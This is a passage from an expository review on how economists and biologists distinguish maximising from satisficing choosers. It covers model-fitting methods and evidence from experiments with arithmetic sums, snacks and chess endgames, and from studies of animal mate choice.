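Predicting choices on menu sizes left out of the fit is a stricter test. Suppose an observer has only the satisficer's average of 0.898 from menus of 20. A maximiser who picks at random 12% of the time would have the same average. But on menus of 80, this maximiser should average 0.929 and take the best option 88% of the time, compared with 0.900 and 7% for the satisficer. The observer makes both predictions before looking at the choices from menus of 80, and so cannot adjust either model to fit them.

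The comparison should include satisficers whose thresholds change. *A Random Attention and Utility Model* (2021) shows that satisficing restricts choices consistently across menus when the threshold is constant and the search order has the same distribution on every menu. One of these restrictions can fail if the threshold depends on the menu. The observer can therefore fit one threshold to all menu sizes, then a separate threshold to each, and compare the scores. Thresholds may also change during a search. *Subjective optimality in finite sequential decision-making* describes a model with an independent threshold at each position in the sequence and a simpler one in which the threshold changes by the same amount at each step.

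The best model in a comparison may still fit the data poorly, so the observer should also simulate choices from it and compare them with the real ones. Caplin and colleagues did this for a model in which students examined every option but made calculation errors. They let the size of the errors vary with the number and complexity of the options, and simulated each menu 1,000 times. For menus of 40 complicated sums, the fitted model predicted that students would miss the best option 44% of the time and lose $2.48 on average. In the experiment, they missed it 81% of the time and lost $8.30 on average.

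### Can the fit recover a threshold?

Before fitting a model to real choices, researchers can fit it to simulated choices and check that it recovers the parameters used to generate them. *Biased expectations about future choice options predict sequential economic decisions* compares only models that passed this kind of check.

*A simple satisficing model* reports a large simulation study of this kind, using menus of 2 to 50 options and 21 thresholds, from one that every option passes to one that none does. Each combination of menu size and threshold had 1,000 simulated data sets, each with 1,000 people making one choice each. The simulations were repeated for four fallbacks: taking the best option, opting out, taking the last option and picking at random.

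With the best-option fallback, the model recovered moderate thresholds fairly well but not extreme ones. Everyone takes the first option when the threshold is very low and uses the fallback when it is very high, so making it more extreme doesn't change the choices. The estimates of very high thresholds looked accurate in the simulations, but only because the fitting program started from the true value and stayed there, since nearby values fit equally well. A recovery test should therefore start the search from several other values.

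Across all the thresholds, menus of five or six options gave the best estimates of a satisficer's threshold, though higher thresholds generally needed longer menus. The case for menus of 20 or more concerns a different task, telling a satisficer from a maximiser. In the same simulations, the satisficing model's largest average advantage over the maximising model grew from about 25 log-likelihood units with 2 options to about 760 with 50.

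Recovery also depends on knowing the search order, at least for models that predict which option on a particular menu the chooser takes. The same authors tested their model on British adults choosing one of 3, 6 or 9 bottles of wine or buying none, and assumed that people read from left to right. Adding a threshold to a standard maximising model improved the log-likelihood by 3, 57 and 186 units respectively. When the maximising model also allowed a separate preference for each position on the screen, adding a threshold improved the fit by less than 2 units at every menu size. The threshold had mostly captured a preference for bottles on the left, so the larger improvements on larger menus are not good evidence that people satisfice more when there are more bottles.

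Another group revealed the bottles one at a time, so the researchers knew the order. Adding the threshold improved this group's fit by 27 units even with position preferences included, and the satisficing model had the better AIC and BIC. The percentile method needs no assumptions about reading order because it requires only that the options be arranged randomly, but it is better to record the order when possible.

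### Fitting several people at once

Satisficers with evenly spread thresholds can choose options with the same average percentile as an even mix of maximisers and random choosers, but the full distribution of percentiles distinguishes the two populations. On long menus, about 15% of the satisficers' choices fall in the bottom half of the pool, compared with 25% of the mixed population's.

On long menus, where nearly everyone finds an acceptable option, the observer can even work backwards to the distribution of thresholds. Let h(p) be the density of thresholds in the population and g(u) the density of chosen percentiles. People with threshold p spread their choices evenly from p to 1, so they contribute 1/(1 − p) to g at every u above p. Adding up over everyone with a threshold below u gives

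g(u) = ∫₀ᵘ h(p)/(1 − p) dp, and therefore h(u) = (1 − u) × g′(u)

where g′ is the slope of g. If g falls anywhere, no mixture of fixed thresholds can explain the choices. A rising g is weaker evidence, since a maximiser's density rises too. The observer should therefore check that long menus of different sizes give the same distribution of thresholds. For maximisers, the apparent thresholds would move towards 1 as the menus grow.

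A similar calculation works when many people choose from one menu. Take the three flats again, Birch worth 90, Ash worth 75 and Cedar worth 40, and suppose that 60% of buyers take Birch, 30% take Ash and 10% take Cedar. If each buyer views the flats in random order:

1. Only people who accept all three flats ever take Cedar, and they do so a third of the time. They must therefore make up 30% of buyers.
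2. These people also take Ash 10% of the time as a share of all choices. The other 20% comes from people who accept only Birch and Ash, and who take each half the time, so they make up 40%.
3. The remaining 30% of buyers always take Birch.

*Identifying Behavioral Types* (Kops, Manzini and colleagues, 2026) gives a general condition for calculations like this. The shares of the types are almost always recoverable if each type can be paired with a different option that it might choose, and never recoverable if no such pairing exists. Here, Cedar is paired with people who accept everything, Ash with people who accept two flats, and Birch with people who always take Birch. But that last group can include both maximisers and satisficers who have a threshold above 75 and fall back on the best flat they have seen. These two types cannot be paired with different flats, so choices from this menu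 cannot show how many of the 30% are maximisers.

The calculation also assumes that everyone else is a satisficer. Dardanoni, Manzini and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring Cognitive Heterogeneity from Aggregate Choices*, study people who differ in how many options they can consider. If everyone has the same tastes, one sufficiently large menu is enough to work out how common each capacity is. If the distribution of tastes is unknown, choices on three occasions are generally enough. This model also fits the flat data perfectly if 30% of buyers consider one random flat, 60% consider two and 10% consider all three. Each model gives a unique answer, but the choice shares can't show which model is right.

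Repeated choices by the same people provide more information. In a finite mixture model, the observer assumes that each person belongs to one of a few types and keeps that type throughout. Each person's likelihood is

π₁ × L₁ + π₂ × L₂ + …

where π₁ is the share of people who belong to type 1 and L₁ is the likelihood of all that person's choices if they do. *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2025) uses a model of this kind, including trembles, to estimate the shares of several behavioural types in an experiment on cooperation. For menu-size data, the types could be maximisers, random choosers and satisficers with several different thresholds.

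Hierarchical models instead give each person their own threshold but assume the thresholds come from a common distribution. The estimate for someone who made few choices therefore also draws on data from the rest of the group. *Hierarchical Bayesian modeling of interoceptive psychophysics* applies this approach to how well people sense their own heartbeat and breathing. With 20 participants and 30 trials each, the model could detect a difference in thresholds of half a standard deviation with 80% power. Those are perceptual thresholds, so a menu-size study would need its own simulation, but the method is the same.

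### When the search order or the menu is unknown

In the example of the three flats, the exact shares of 30%, 40% and 30% depended on the viewing order being random. In *Identifying Heterogeneous Decision Rules From Choices When Menus Are Unobserved*, Epstein and Patel (2024) work out what can still be inferred without knowing the order. One of their applications is to satisficers with different thresholds and unknown search orders. Suppose again that 60% of buyers take Birch, 30% take Ash and 10% take Cedar, that all of them are satisficers and that each accepts at least one flat. Epstein and Patel's result implies that, if nothing is known about the order, a group of buyers can't be larger than the share of choices that went to flats its members might take.

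People who accept only Birch can therefore be anywhere from 0 to 60% of buyers. Together with those who accept only Birch and Ash, they can make up at most 90%, so at least 10% accept everything. All buyers could accept everything if they tend to see Birch first. Shuffling the options is useful because random order narrows these ranges to a single answer.

If the menus are also unknown, the limits can be even weaker. Epstein and Patel point out that if any option might have been the only one available, every pattern of choices fits every mixture of types. Knowing something about the menus helps, for example that each had at least two options.

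The percentile method requires the observer to know the size of each menu but not its contents. Without the size, an average percentile of 0.9 could come from a maximiser with nine options or from a satisficer with a threshold of 0.8 and a long menu. The distribution of percentiles would still help distinguish them, since the maximiser would choose an option below 0.8 on 13% of menus and the satisficer almost never would.

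### Misleading values, menus and slopes

Researchers sometimes infer the value of options from the same choices they want to explain. This is circular, since options that satisficers choose only because they are at the top of the list will then count as the best. Researchers can avoid this by measuring values separately, for instance by asking people to rate each option alone before the experiment.

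*Comparison-Based Choices* (2017) describes a method that works without measured values for some choosers. It considers someone who takes the best option on a menu with one fixed probability, the second best with another, and so on. An observer can recover these probabilities from choices alone by offering every menu of k options from a set of k + 1 many times. But the method requires the probabilities to be the same on every menu and to differ from one another. A satisficer meets neither condition, because the number of acceptable options varies between menus and the satisficer takes all of them equally often when the order is random.

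Measured option values can also mislead if the chooser perceives different ones. According to *Feasible Search Behavior* (2026), estimates of search costs and preferences are highly sensitive to the usual assumption that consumers learn an option's full value when they inspect it. In a menu-size study, a buyer who can't judge a flat from a short viewing may seem to have a low acceptance threshold.

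A different problem arises when the quality of the options changes with menu size. Suppose flats on short lists score evenly from 0 to 100 and flats on long lists score evenly from 20 to 120, because agents in richer districts have more to offer. A satisficer with a threshold of 80 averages about 90 on short lists that contain several acceptable flats, and 100 on long ones. The rise looks like maximising or a rising threshold. If the observer calculates percentiles separately for each list size, the average percentile of the chosen flat drops from 0.9 to 0.8, which looks like a falling threshold even though the threshold is still 80. Plotting the average value of all the options against menu size would reveal the problem before any fitting.

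A regression on the logarithm of menu size can't distinguish a maximiser from a satisficer over a narrow range of menu sizes. Across menus of 5, 10 and 20, a straight line in ln n accounts for 91% of the variation in expected percentile for a satisficer with a threshold at percentile 0.8, and 98% for a maximiser. Both slopes are positive, so an observer who takes a rising line as a sign of maximising would misclassify the satisficer. Extended to menus of 80, the satisficer's line predicts an average percentile of 0.98, but the true figure is 0.90. The maximiser's line predicts 1.08, which is impossible because the highest percentile is 1.

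## What happens when people choose from larger menus?

People miss the best option more often when the menu is larger, but the option they choose is usually no worse than the one they choose from a small menu. This pattern appears in an experiment with sums of money, two eye-tracking experiments with snacks and a very large collection of chess moves. Neither a perfect maximiser nor a satisficer with one fixed threshold would produce all of these results.

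### Sums of money

The arithmetic experiment by Caplin and colleagues is the closest match to the theory, because the experimenters knew exactly what every option was worth. Each option was a sum written out in words, with three additions or subtractions if it was easy and seven if it was hard. In the standard version, 22 students made 657 choices with no time limit. Each round began with an option worth $0 already selected. At the end, the experimenters picked two rounds at random and paid each student the value of their choices in those rounds.

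Students missed the best option in a larger share of rounds when menus were larger. Their loss, which is the value of the best option on the menu minus the value of the option they took, also rose with menu size.

| Menu size | Easy sums: missed the best | Easy sums: average loss | Hard sums: missed the best | Hard sums: average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7% | $0.41 | 24% | $1.69 |
| 20 | 22% | $1.10 | 56% | $4.00 |
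| 40 | 29% | $2.30 | 65% | $7.12 |

A perfect maximiser would lose nothing at any menu size, so the losses in the table rule out perfect maximising. They don't show that the students were satisficing, because a noisy maximiser's loss also grows with menu size.

Another 76 students took the two-minute version that paid them for their selection at a random moment, and they usually did worse. To see how much of this was due to the time limit, the experimenters gave another group the standard task with a two-minute limit. Averaged over all menu sizes and both difficulty levels, students missed the best option 34% of the time with no limit, 40% with the limit and 44% when the payment moment was random. So the time limit explains some of the difference, but the weaker incentive to keep searching seems to matter too.

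### Did the chosen sums get better?

The average loss can grow with menu size while the average chosen value rises, stays flat or falls, because the best option also improves as the menu grows. Subtracting the average loss from the expected maximum reconstructs the average chosen value. For exponential values with a mean of $4 and a cut-off at $35, the expected maximum is $11.67 for 10 options, $14.31 for 20 and $16.98 for 40. The table compares the reconstructed curves with a perfect maximiser and two satisficers who take the best option seen if none is good enough.

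| Menu size | Maximiser | Easy sums (reconstructed) | Satisficer, threshold $10 | Hard sums (reconstructed) | Satisficer, threshold $6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $11.7 | $11.3 | $11.2 | $10.0 | $9.6 |
| 20 | $14.3 | $13.2 | $13.0 | $10.3 | $10.0 |
| 40 | $17.0 | $14.7 | $13.8 | $9.9 | $10.0 |

With easy sums, the curve rises more slowly than a maximiser's and a little faster than that of a satisficer with a $10 threshold. With hard sums, it is flat, and a satisficer with a $6 threshold would produce almost the same averages. The values were the same in both versions, so making the options harder to evaluate was enough to flatten the curve.

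These curves are only estimates, because the experimenters generated just 12 sets of values for each menu size. The value of the best of n exponential options has a standard deviation of about $5, so the average over 12 menus will typically differ from the theoretical average by about $1.50. The estimated rise of $3.40 for easy sums could therefore easily be wrong by $2.

The reported losses also suggest that the real maxima were higher than the theoretical ones. Caplin and colleagues report an average loss of $3.12 over all the standard rounds, or 17% of the maximum, which implies an average maximum of about $18. The theoretical maxima average just under $15, and chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference with 36 sets of values. Another possible explanation is that the 17% is an average of each round's percentage. Students lose the most dollars when the menu contains an exceptional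 option, and averaging percentages gives those rounds less weight. Caplin and colleagues' published replication data should allow a reader to replace the theoretical maxima with the real ones.

The comparison between easy and hard sums is more reliable because the same sets of values appeared in both versions. Any error in the maximum moves both curves by the same amount at a given menu size, so it doesn't affect the gap between them. Harder sums lowered the value of the chosen option by about $1.30 on menus of 10 and $4.80 on menus of 40.

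### Why did the thresholds rise?

In both versions, the computer recorded every change of selection, which gives much better evidence of how people searched than their final choices do. If people evaluate options one at a time and keep the best so far, each new selection should be worth at least as much as the last. In the standard version, people switched to a worse option in only 8% of rounds.

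The timing of the last switch also fits satisficing better than a fixed time budget. Students who found a valuable option with their first selection stopped quickly, while those who switched several times took much longer. A student who had decided in advance to search for a minute would take about a minute in either case.

Caplin and colleagues estimated the threshold from these records, treating a switch as a decision to continue and a final selection as a decision to stop. For the version with a random payment moment, the thresholds were:

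| Menu size | Easy sums | Hard sums |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $9.54 | $6.36 |
| 20 | $11.18 | $9.95 |
| 40 | $15.54 | $10.84 |

The lower thresholds for hard sums fit the theory of optimal search with a constant cost, but the rise in thresholds of more than 60% between menus of 10 and 40 does not. Caplin and colleagues suggest that students may have searched too much in large menus, perhaps because they expected to regret missing something. They also suggest that students may have been following a rule of thumb from everyday life. A shopper who doesn't know how quality is distributed has good reason to look at more products in a bigger shop, and might keep the habit in a laboratory where the distribution is known.

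Some of the rise could come from how the method identifies stopping. Suppose a student has no threshold and checks the whole menu, but overlooks each option half the time. The student has selected the first sum on the screen, $10, and at least one better sum is available. On a menu of 10, the student overlooks every better sum 42% of the time and so never switches, which the method records as a decision to stop at $10. On a menu of 40, this happens only 17% of the time, because there are usually several better sums and the student would have to overlook them all. The student therefore seems pickier on the larger menu, despite having no threshold.

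Some students probably overlooked options. In the version with a random payment moment, about half tended to search from the top of the screen to the bottom. If they had examined every option on the way down, their current selection would always have been the best so far. This was true about 92% of the time with easy sums, but only about 58% of the time with hard sums.

### Can the thresholds explain the losses?

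If the students were threshold satisficers, their estimated thresholds should predict how much they lost. If option values are exponentially distributed with mean m, the satisficer's choice exceeds the threshold by m on average, while the best of K acceptable options exceeds it by m × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K). The loss for a given K is the difference between these two amounts, or zero when K is 0 or 1, and the predicted loss is its average over the possible values of K.

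The table applies this to the standard version, using the thresholds that Caplin and colleagues estimated for it and allowing for the $35 cut-off.

| Sums and menu size | Estimated threshold | Loss the threshold predicts | Observed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, 10 | $10.05 | $0.4 | $0.41 |
| Easy, 20 | $11.73 | $0.7 | $1.10 |
| Easy, 40 | $16.38 | $0.3 | $2.30 |
| Hard, 10 | $8.41 | $0.9 | $1.69 |
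| Hard, 20 | $8.39 | $2.3 | $4.00 |
| Hard, 40 | $10.39 | $2.9 | $7.12 |

The prediction is accurate for menus of 10 easy sums and too low for all the other menus. For menus of 40 easy sums, the observed loss is about seven times the predicted loss. Half of all menus of 40 would contain no option that reached the $16.38 threshold, and a satisficer who searched one of these menus to the end would then take the best option. The students must often have stopped searching before the end or missed good options.

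The students' mistakes also cost more than satisficing predicts. On menus of 40 hard sums, a satisficer with the estimated threshold would miss the best option 54% of the time, not far below the students' 65%. But each miss would cost the satisficer about $5, whereas the students' misses cost about $11. The students often settled for sums well below the estimated threshold.

The mismatch may be partly because the threshold estimates leave out students who never switched or whose behaviour did not fit a threshold, while the losses include everyone. Higher real maxima would also increase the observed losses. Even among the students in the estimates, the thresholds matched only about three-quarters of decisions to stop or continue on menus of 40. They would match half the decisions of someone who stopped at random.

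The rival noisy-maximiser model fits the students' choices in the standard version only if their errors have a standard deviation of $1.90 for 10 easy sums and $6.50 for 40 hard ones, when the average sum was worth just $4. The errors have to grow with menu size, which is odd because adding 30 options does not make any single sum harder to calculate. The model also predicted more switches to worse options than students made.

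This model predicts a loss of $2.48 on menus of 40 hard sums, but students in the version with a random payment moment lost $8.30. Caplin and colleagues also count this gap against the model. But a satisficer with the estimated threshold of $10.84 would lose about $2.50, so the size of the loss is equally bad for both models. The order and timing of the switches are better evidence for satisficing. The losses suggest that the students also skipped options, ran out of time or gave up.

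### Snacks in three seconds

Photographs of familiar snacks take far less effort to evaluate than sums, so people have less reason to stop early. In *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure*, Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) asked 41 hungry students to rate 70 snacks from −5 to 5, then gave them 75 menus of 4, 9 or 16 snacks. The students had three seconds to choose from each menu, while an eye tracker recorded what they looked at. At the end, one round was selected at random. Students could eat the snack they had chosen in that round, but lost $3 if they hadn't chosen in time.

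The experiment compared three models, all of which assume that people look at snacks in an order unrelated to their value:

- A maximiser with no search costs looks at as many snacks as time allows and then takes the best one seen.
- A satisficer stops at the first snack that reaches a threshold, or when time runs out.
- A hybrid chooser may stop after any snack. The chance of stopping rises with the time spent and with the value of the best snack seen so far, and the chooser then usually takes that snack.

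A maximiser should almost never stop before the deadline and always stop when it arrives, but people's chance of stopping rose gradually with each snack. A satisficer's chance of stopping should jump from zero to 100% once a snack reaches the threshold, but in the first two seconds people's chance of stopping rose gradually with the snack's rating and never passed 50%.

Averaging over people with different thresholds could turn a sudden jump into a gradual rise, but it would not easily explain why people kept looking at least half the time after finding a snack they rated very highly. Anyone whose threshold was within the range of the ratings should have stopped at a top-rated snack.

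Reutskaja and colleagues concluded that the hybrid model fits best. They set its parameters separately for each menu size to match people's actual response times and choice quality, so the match on those two measures is weak evidence for the model. The number of snacks people looked at is a better test, and the model overestimated it only slightly.

The choice-quality score compares the chosen snack with the average and the best on its menu. A score of 0% means the choice was no better than the menu average, and 100% means it was the best available. Multiplying the scores by the expected maximum of Gaussian values gives the menu-size curve in the table. This conversion is rough because the ratings were whole numbers with an upper limit.

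| Menu size | Snacks looked at | Quality score | Estimated chosen value, in standard deviations | Maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.3 | 71% | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 9 | 4.9 | 58% | 0.86 | 1.49 |
| 16 | 5.5 | 50% | 0.88 | 1.77 |

The score drops as the menu grows, but the estimated quality of the chosen snack rises and then almost levels off. This happens mostly because people look at only some of the snacks. They looked at an average of 3.3 on the menu of 4, 4.9 on the mid-sized menu and 5.5 on the menu of 16. The best of that many random snacks would average about 0.90, 1.15 and 1.22 standard deviations above the mean, respectively. The snacks people chose were between 70% and 80% as far above it.

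The remaining shortfall came partly from imperfect memory. People chose the best snack they had seen 76% of the time on menus of 4 and 69% of the time on menus of 16. They chose it 83% of the time when it was the last new snack they looked at, but only 38% of the time when they had looked at four others since. A model in which people always return to the best option seen therefore overestimates how well they choose, even when the search lasts less than two seconds.

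Position also had a large effect. With nine snacks, people nearly always looked first at the one in the centre and were about 60% more likely than average to choose it. The quality score was 91% when the best snacks happened to be where a person tended to look, and 30% when the worst ones were there. The experimenters placed the snacks at random, so the effect of position on quality averages out over many menus.

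### Snacks with no time limit

The three-second deadline might have forced people to stop early. Thomas, Molter and Krajbich (2021), in *Uncovering the computational mechanisms underlying many-alternative choice*, removed the deadline and used larger menus. Forty-nine people each made 200 choices from menus of 9, 16, 25 or 36 snacks, drawn from a set of 80, and afterwards rated every snack from −3 to 3.

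Even without a deadline, people did not look at everything. The share of the menu they looked at fell by about 1.5 percentage points for each extra snack, or about 41 points between menus of 9 and 36. They spent about 85 milliseconds longer for each extra snack. At every menu size, 84% of their choices had the highest rating among the snacks they had looked at.

Strict satisficing predicts that people who leave some snacks unexamined will always choose the last one they looked at. They did so only 44% of the time, and usually went back to one they had seen earlier.

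If people stay equally accurate at choosing among the snacks they see, the quality of their choice depends mainly on how many snacks they look at. That number can rise even when the share of the menu they look at falls. For example, someone who looked at 90% of a menu of 9 would see about 8 snacks. If that share fell by 41 percentage points on a menu of 36, they would see 49% of it, or about 18 snacks. If the snacks' values are Gaussian, the best of 18 is on average 0.4 standard deviations higher in value than the best of 8.

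However, the ratings might not show that improvement, because only seven ratings were possible. As with five-star restaurants, even a maximiser's average rating stops rising once nearly every menu contains a top-rated snack, so a plateau would be poor evidence of satisficing. The data from this experiment are public, so readers can calculate how the average rating of the chosen snack changes with menu size.

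Thomas and colleagues compared three kinds of model. One was the hybrid model of stopping, which they call probabilistic satisficing. In the other two, evidence for each snack builds up over time, and the person chooses the first snack with enough evidence. In one of these, the evidence for a snack doesn't depend on the other snacks, much like checking it against a standard. In the other, it depends on how the snack compares with the best alternative. Each model came in two versions. In the passive version, looking at a snack only makes it available for choice. In the active version, a snack also seems more valuable the longer a person looks at it.

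The active versions fitted between 82% and 94% of people best, depending on menu size. Probabilistic satisficing with active gaze was the best fit for more people than any other model at every size (39% of people on menus of 9, 65% on 16, 47% on 25 and 51% on 36). Its advantage over the comparison model grew with menu size, but the overall difference between the two was not statistically significant at any size. The comparison model better reproduced how strongly looking and choosing went together. One peer reviewer of the paper by Thomas and colleagues remarked that this mixed result left it unclear how people make these choices.

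Familiarity is another complication, because each snack appeared about 50 times over the experiment and people could learn which ones they wanted and search for those. For each extra point they had given a snack in their ratings, people were about 2 percentage points more likely to look at it, which slightly violates the condition that search order should be unrelated to value. Thomas and colleagues suggest that satisficing might work well at a familiar vending machine, while someone at a new restaurant has more need to compare the dishes.

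### Chess moves

Chess provides menus outside the laboratory whose best options are known for certain. Salant and Spenkuch (2022), in *Complexity and Choice*, analysed about 227 million decisions by nearly a quarter of a million experienced players on Lichess. They used endgames with at most six pieces, which computers have solved, so each legal move is known to lead to a win, a draw or a loss if both sides then play perfectly. The sample contains only positions with at least one winning move and at least one that didn't win. Players had 20.6 moves to choose from on average, of which 15.5 were winning, and they failed to choose a winning move 6% of the time.

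Salant and Spenkuch test for satisficing using the complexity of moves rather than the size of menus. They measure complexity by the number of moves needed to force checkmate, and assume that players judge complex moves less accurately. They compare a noisy maximiser with a satisficer who makes the same errors and has a threshold between a draw and a win.

Maximisers and satisficers should respond differently to complexity. Suppose the gap between a draw and a win is 1, the satisficer's threshold is halfway between them, and a player's errors in judging a winning move have a standard deviation of 0.25 if the move is simple and 1 if it is complex. A satisficer accepts a simple winning move 98% of the time they consider it, but a complex one 69% of the time, because larger errors are more likely to push the move's estimated value below the threshold. If a maximiser compares five simple winning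 moves with one complex one, the complex move seems best about 39% of the time and each simple move about 12%. This is because larger errors are also more likely to push a move's estimated value above all the others.

The players' choices matched the prediction for satisficers. Players were about 30 percentage points more likely to choose the simplest winning move on a menu than the most complex one. Most of the games were fast, with a median thinking time of one second per move, and few players could compare 20 moves in that time. But the same tendency appeared in slow games, on menus of ten moves or fewer, and when even the simplest win was at least 50 moves long.

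Salant and Spenkuch (2024), in *Complexity and Satisficing*, extended the argument to maximisers who first narrow the menu down and then compare what is left. If one winning move becomes more complex, these maximisers should choose the other winning moves less often, while satisficers should choose them more often. The data again fitted satisficing better. The test rejected maximising for more than 80% of players with at least 1,000 recorded choices. In an experiment in the same paper, nearly 4,000 chess players judged whether given moves were winning, drawing or losing. They were less accurate for more complex moves, as the argument requires.

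The conclusion depends on treating all winning moves as equally valuable. A player may prefer a checkmate in 5 moves to one in 40 because it leaves fewer chances for a later mistake, or because time is short. A maximiser with this preference would also favour simple wins, and would switch to a different winning move if the first one took longer to win. The complexity test is strong evidence against a maximiser who cares only about the theoretical result, but weaker evidence against one who allows for their own mistakes.

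In the 2022 paper's raw data, players made fewer mistakes on larger menus, but only because larger menus contained a higher share of winning moves. An extra winning move lowered the mistake rate by 0.28 percentage points. An extra losing move raised it by 0.25 points and an extra drawing move raised it by 0.81, presumably because a draw is easier to mistake for a win than a loss is. When the shares of winning, drawing and losing moves were held constant, each additional move lowered the mistake rate by 0.017 points, so going from 10 moves to 40 would lower it by only about half a point.

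That flat line fits a logit chooser and a satisficer equally well. A satisficer nearly always finds an acceptable move before the menu runs out. For a logit chooser, if all moves of one type are equally complex, the probability of a mistake depends only on the proportion of each type, so it stays the same when the number of each type is multiplied by the same factor. The menu-size result in chess therefore does not help distinguish satisficing from noisy maximising.

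### Why do the studies disagree?

The clearest conflict is over whether large menus harm choice. Losses grew with menu size in the arithmetic experiment, but mistakes in chess did not. Most of this difference comes from how the studies measure quality, and they largely agree when it is measured in the same way. The arithmetic experiment compares each choice with the single best option, which gets better as the menu grows. In chess, the best result is always a win, and about three-quarters of the moves achieve it. Holding the mix of chess moves constant is like drawing sums from the same distribution at every menu size. When sums were drawn that way, the estimated value of the chosen hard sum was also nearly constant, at about $10.

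The distribution of values also affects how much people lose by missing the best option. Reutskaja and colleagues point out that people did fairly well on large menus of snacks, even though they saw only a third of the options, because a large menu has several snacks almost as good as the best. This holds for ratings with an upper limit but not for exponential values, where the gap between the best and second-best options averages m at every menu size. In the arithmetic experiment, the gap was about $4 whether the menu had 10 sums or 40, so missing the best one remained expensive.

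Results also differ on strict thresholds. Caplin and colleagues found broad support for them, while both snack experiments produced evidence against them. This may be partly because snacks are quicker to evaluate. In the timed experiment, people spent about a third of a second on each snack, so continuing after a good one took little extra time. Adding and subtracting seven numbers written in words, as in Caplin and colleagues' experiment, takes much longer, which gives people more reason to stop.

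The experiments also recorded search differently. An eye tracker can record someone finding a good snack, looking at three more and then going back to it. In the arithmetic experiment, the computer recorded only changes of selection, so if a student did the same thing, it would not record the last three looks. If the student had missed the best sum, the method would count this as stopping at the good one. Some of the apparent support for strict thresholds could therefore come from people who were following something closer to the hybrid rule.

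In all three experiments that tracked people's searches, people were less ready to stop searching on larger menus. Students in the arithmetic task had higher estimated thresholds on larger menus. In the timed snack experiment, people searched for about 1.1 seconds on menus of 4 and about 1.5 seconds on menus of 9 and 16. In the experiment with no time limit, people were less likely to stop on a larger menu, even after searching for as long and finding something equally good. Menu size would affect the search of a satisficer with one fixed threshold only because a small menu can run out of options sooner.

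The hybrid rule might reconcile the snack results with the chess results, but nobody in these studies tested it on both. A hybrid chooser who stops soon after finding one good move would behave like the satisficer in the complexity test, while one who usually collects several good moves and then takes the one that seems best would behave more like a maximiser. Salant and Spenkuch similarly note that a satisficer who reaches the end of the list and falls back on the best-seeming option is harder to distinguish from a maximiser.

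## What has the study of animal mate choice found about the same two rules?

Biologists have compared maximising and satisficing since 1980, because the females of many species visit several males before mating with one. The males are the options, and a male's quality is how much mating with him adds to the female's reproductive success. A female who follows the best-of-n rule visits a fixed number of males, n, and returns to mate with the best one. She is a maximiser who also chooses the number of options. A female who follows the threshold rule is a satisficer and mates with the first male who is good enough.

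In 1980, Janetos worked out how the average quality of a female's mate depends on the number of males she examines. He compared best-of-n with random mating, a fixed threshold, and a fixed threshold with a last-chance option for females who find no male that meets it. Best-of-n always gave the highest average quality, especially with about five or more males, and random mating gave the lowest. The results for the two threshold rules converged as the number of males grew, as the satisficer's formula predicts.

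Best-of-n was certain to do best in this comparison because all the rules chose from the same number of males, and no rule can do better on average than taking the best of them.

### What a search cost changes

In 1990, Real added a penalty for each male a female inspects, such as the energy she uses or the risk of meeting a predator. This can reverse the ranking of the two rules. Suppose male quality is Gaussian and there are ten males. One female inspects all ten and takes the best. Another takes the first male at least one standard deviation above the mean, or returns to the best one if none qualifies. The first female's mate averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The second's averages 1.39, but she inspects only 5.2 males on average. If each inspection subtracts 0.083 standard deviations of quality, the averages fall to 0.71 for the first female and 0.95 for the second.

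The two rules give a female the same net payoff when each inspection reduces it by about 0.03. When the reduction is smaller, a threshold of 1 is too low, but she can do better by raising it. If each inspection reduces her payoff by 0.0085, a threshold of 2 leaves her with 1.46, compared with 1.45 for choosing the best of ten.

A best-of-n female can also adjust to the search cost by inspecting fewer males. At a cost of 0.083 per male, her best sample size is seven, which leaves her with an average of 0.77 after search costs. With an unlimited supply of males, the threshold female would be left with an average of 1.00, which equals her threshold, as in McCall's model of job search.

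Real showed that the best threshold does at least as well as the best sample size when quality follows a bell curve with its ends cut off. Wiegmann, Angeloni and colleagues (2013) report in *Mate choice decisions by searchers* that this result holds for any distribution and any search cost, because a female who decides after each male can always continue to the nth, so being free to stop earlier cannot hurt her on average. Wiegmann and colleagues stress that this contradicts a common belief among biologists that low search costs favour best-of-n.

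The result assumes that females know the distribution of male quality. Luttbeg found in 2002 that best-of-n can do better than the threshold rule when they misjudge the mean. Suppose the females in the example think the average male is one standard deviation better than he really is. The best sample size depends on the spread of quality, not its mean, so the best-of-n female still inspects seven males and is left with 0.77. The threshold female raises her threshold from 1 to 2, which only 2.3% of males reach. If she never corrects the mistake and the supply of males is unlimited, she inspects 44 males on average and is left with −1.29, far worse than if she had mated with the first male. If she instead underestimates the mean by the same amount, she is left with 0.63, still less than the best-of-n female.

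A female can avoid such mistakes by watching males before she starts to choose. *Mate Choice and the Evolutionary Stability of a Fixed Threshold* (Cheng, Seubert and Wiegmann, 2014) proves that a threshold she calculates from the males she has observed approaches the best threshold as she observes more of them.

### Why is it hard to infer the rule from visits?

Wild animals usually choose among only a few potential mates. Roff and Fairbairn (2014), in *The evolution of phenotypes and genetic parameters under preferential mating*, collected estimates for 20 species and found that females sampled 4.5 males on average, with a median of 2.9. The most any female sampled was 24, in a species of fiddler crab. With so few options, the predicted quality of the chosen mate is often similar for maximisers and satisficers.

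Researchers also can't observe a male's quality directly, only traits such as his size or his call. Equal differences in a trait may not mean equal differences in quality, since an extra centimetre might matter a lot among small males but hardly at all among large ones. Wiegmann and colleagues suggest measuring how attractive females find different values of the trait and using that in place of quality. Percentiles avoid part of the problem, because a male's percentile for the trait matches his percentile for quality as long as a higher value of the trait always means higher quality.

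A trait may be an imperfect guide to a male's quality. *Mate choice and uncertainty in the decision process* (Wiegmann and Angeloni, 2007) shows that this uncertainty doesn't change the best decisions under either rule, provided the average quality of males with each trait value stays the same. But a threshold on the trait is sure to be the best rule only if average quality rises with the trait. If the very largest males were often unhealthy, a female might do best to accept medium-sized males and reject the smallest and largest.

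Making search harder doesn't show which rule females use either. Wiegmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which female sticklebacks had to swim against a current to reach males, and became more willing to accept less attractive ones. Females would do this whether they compared fewer males or lowered their threshold for accepting one.

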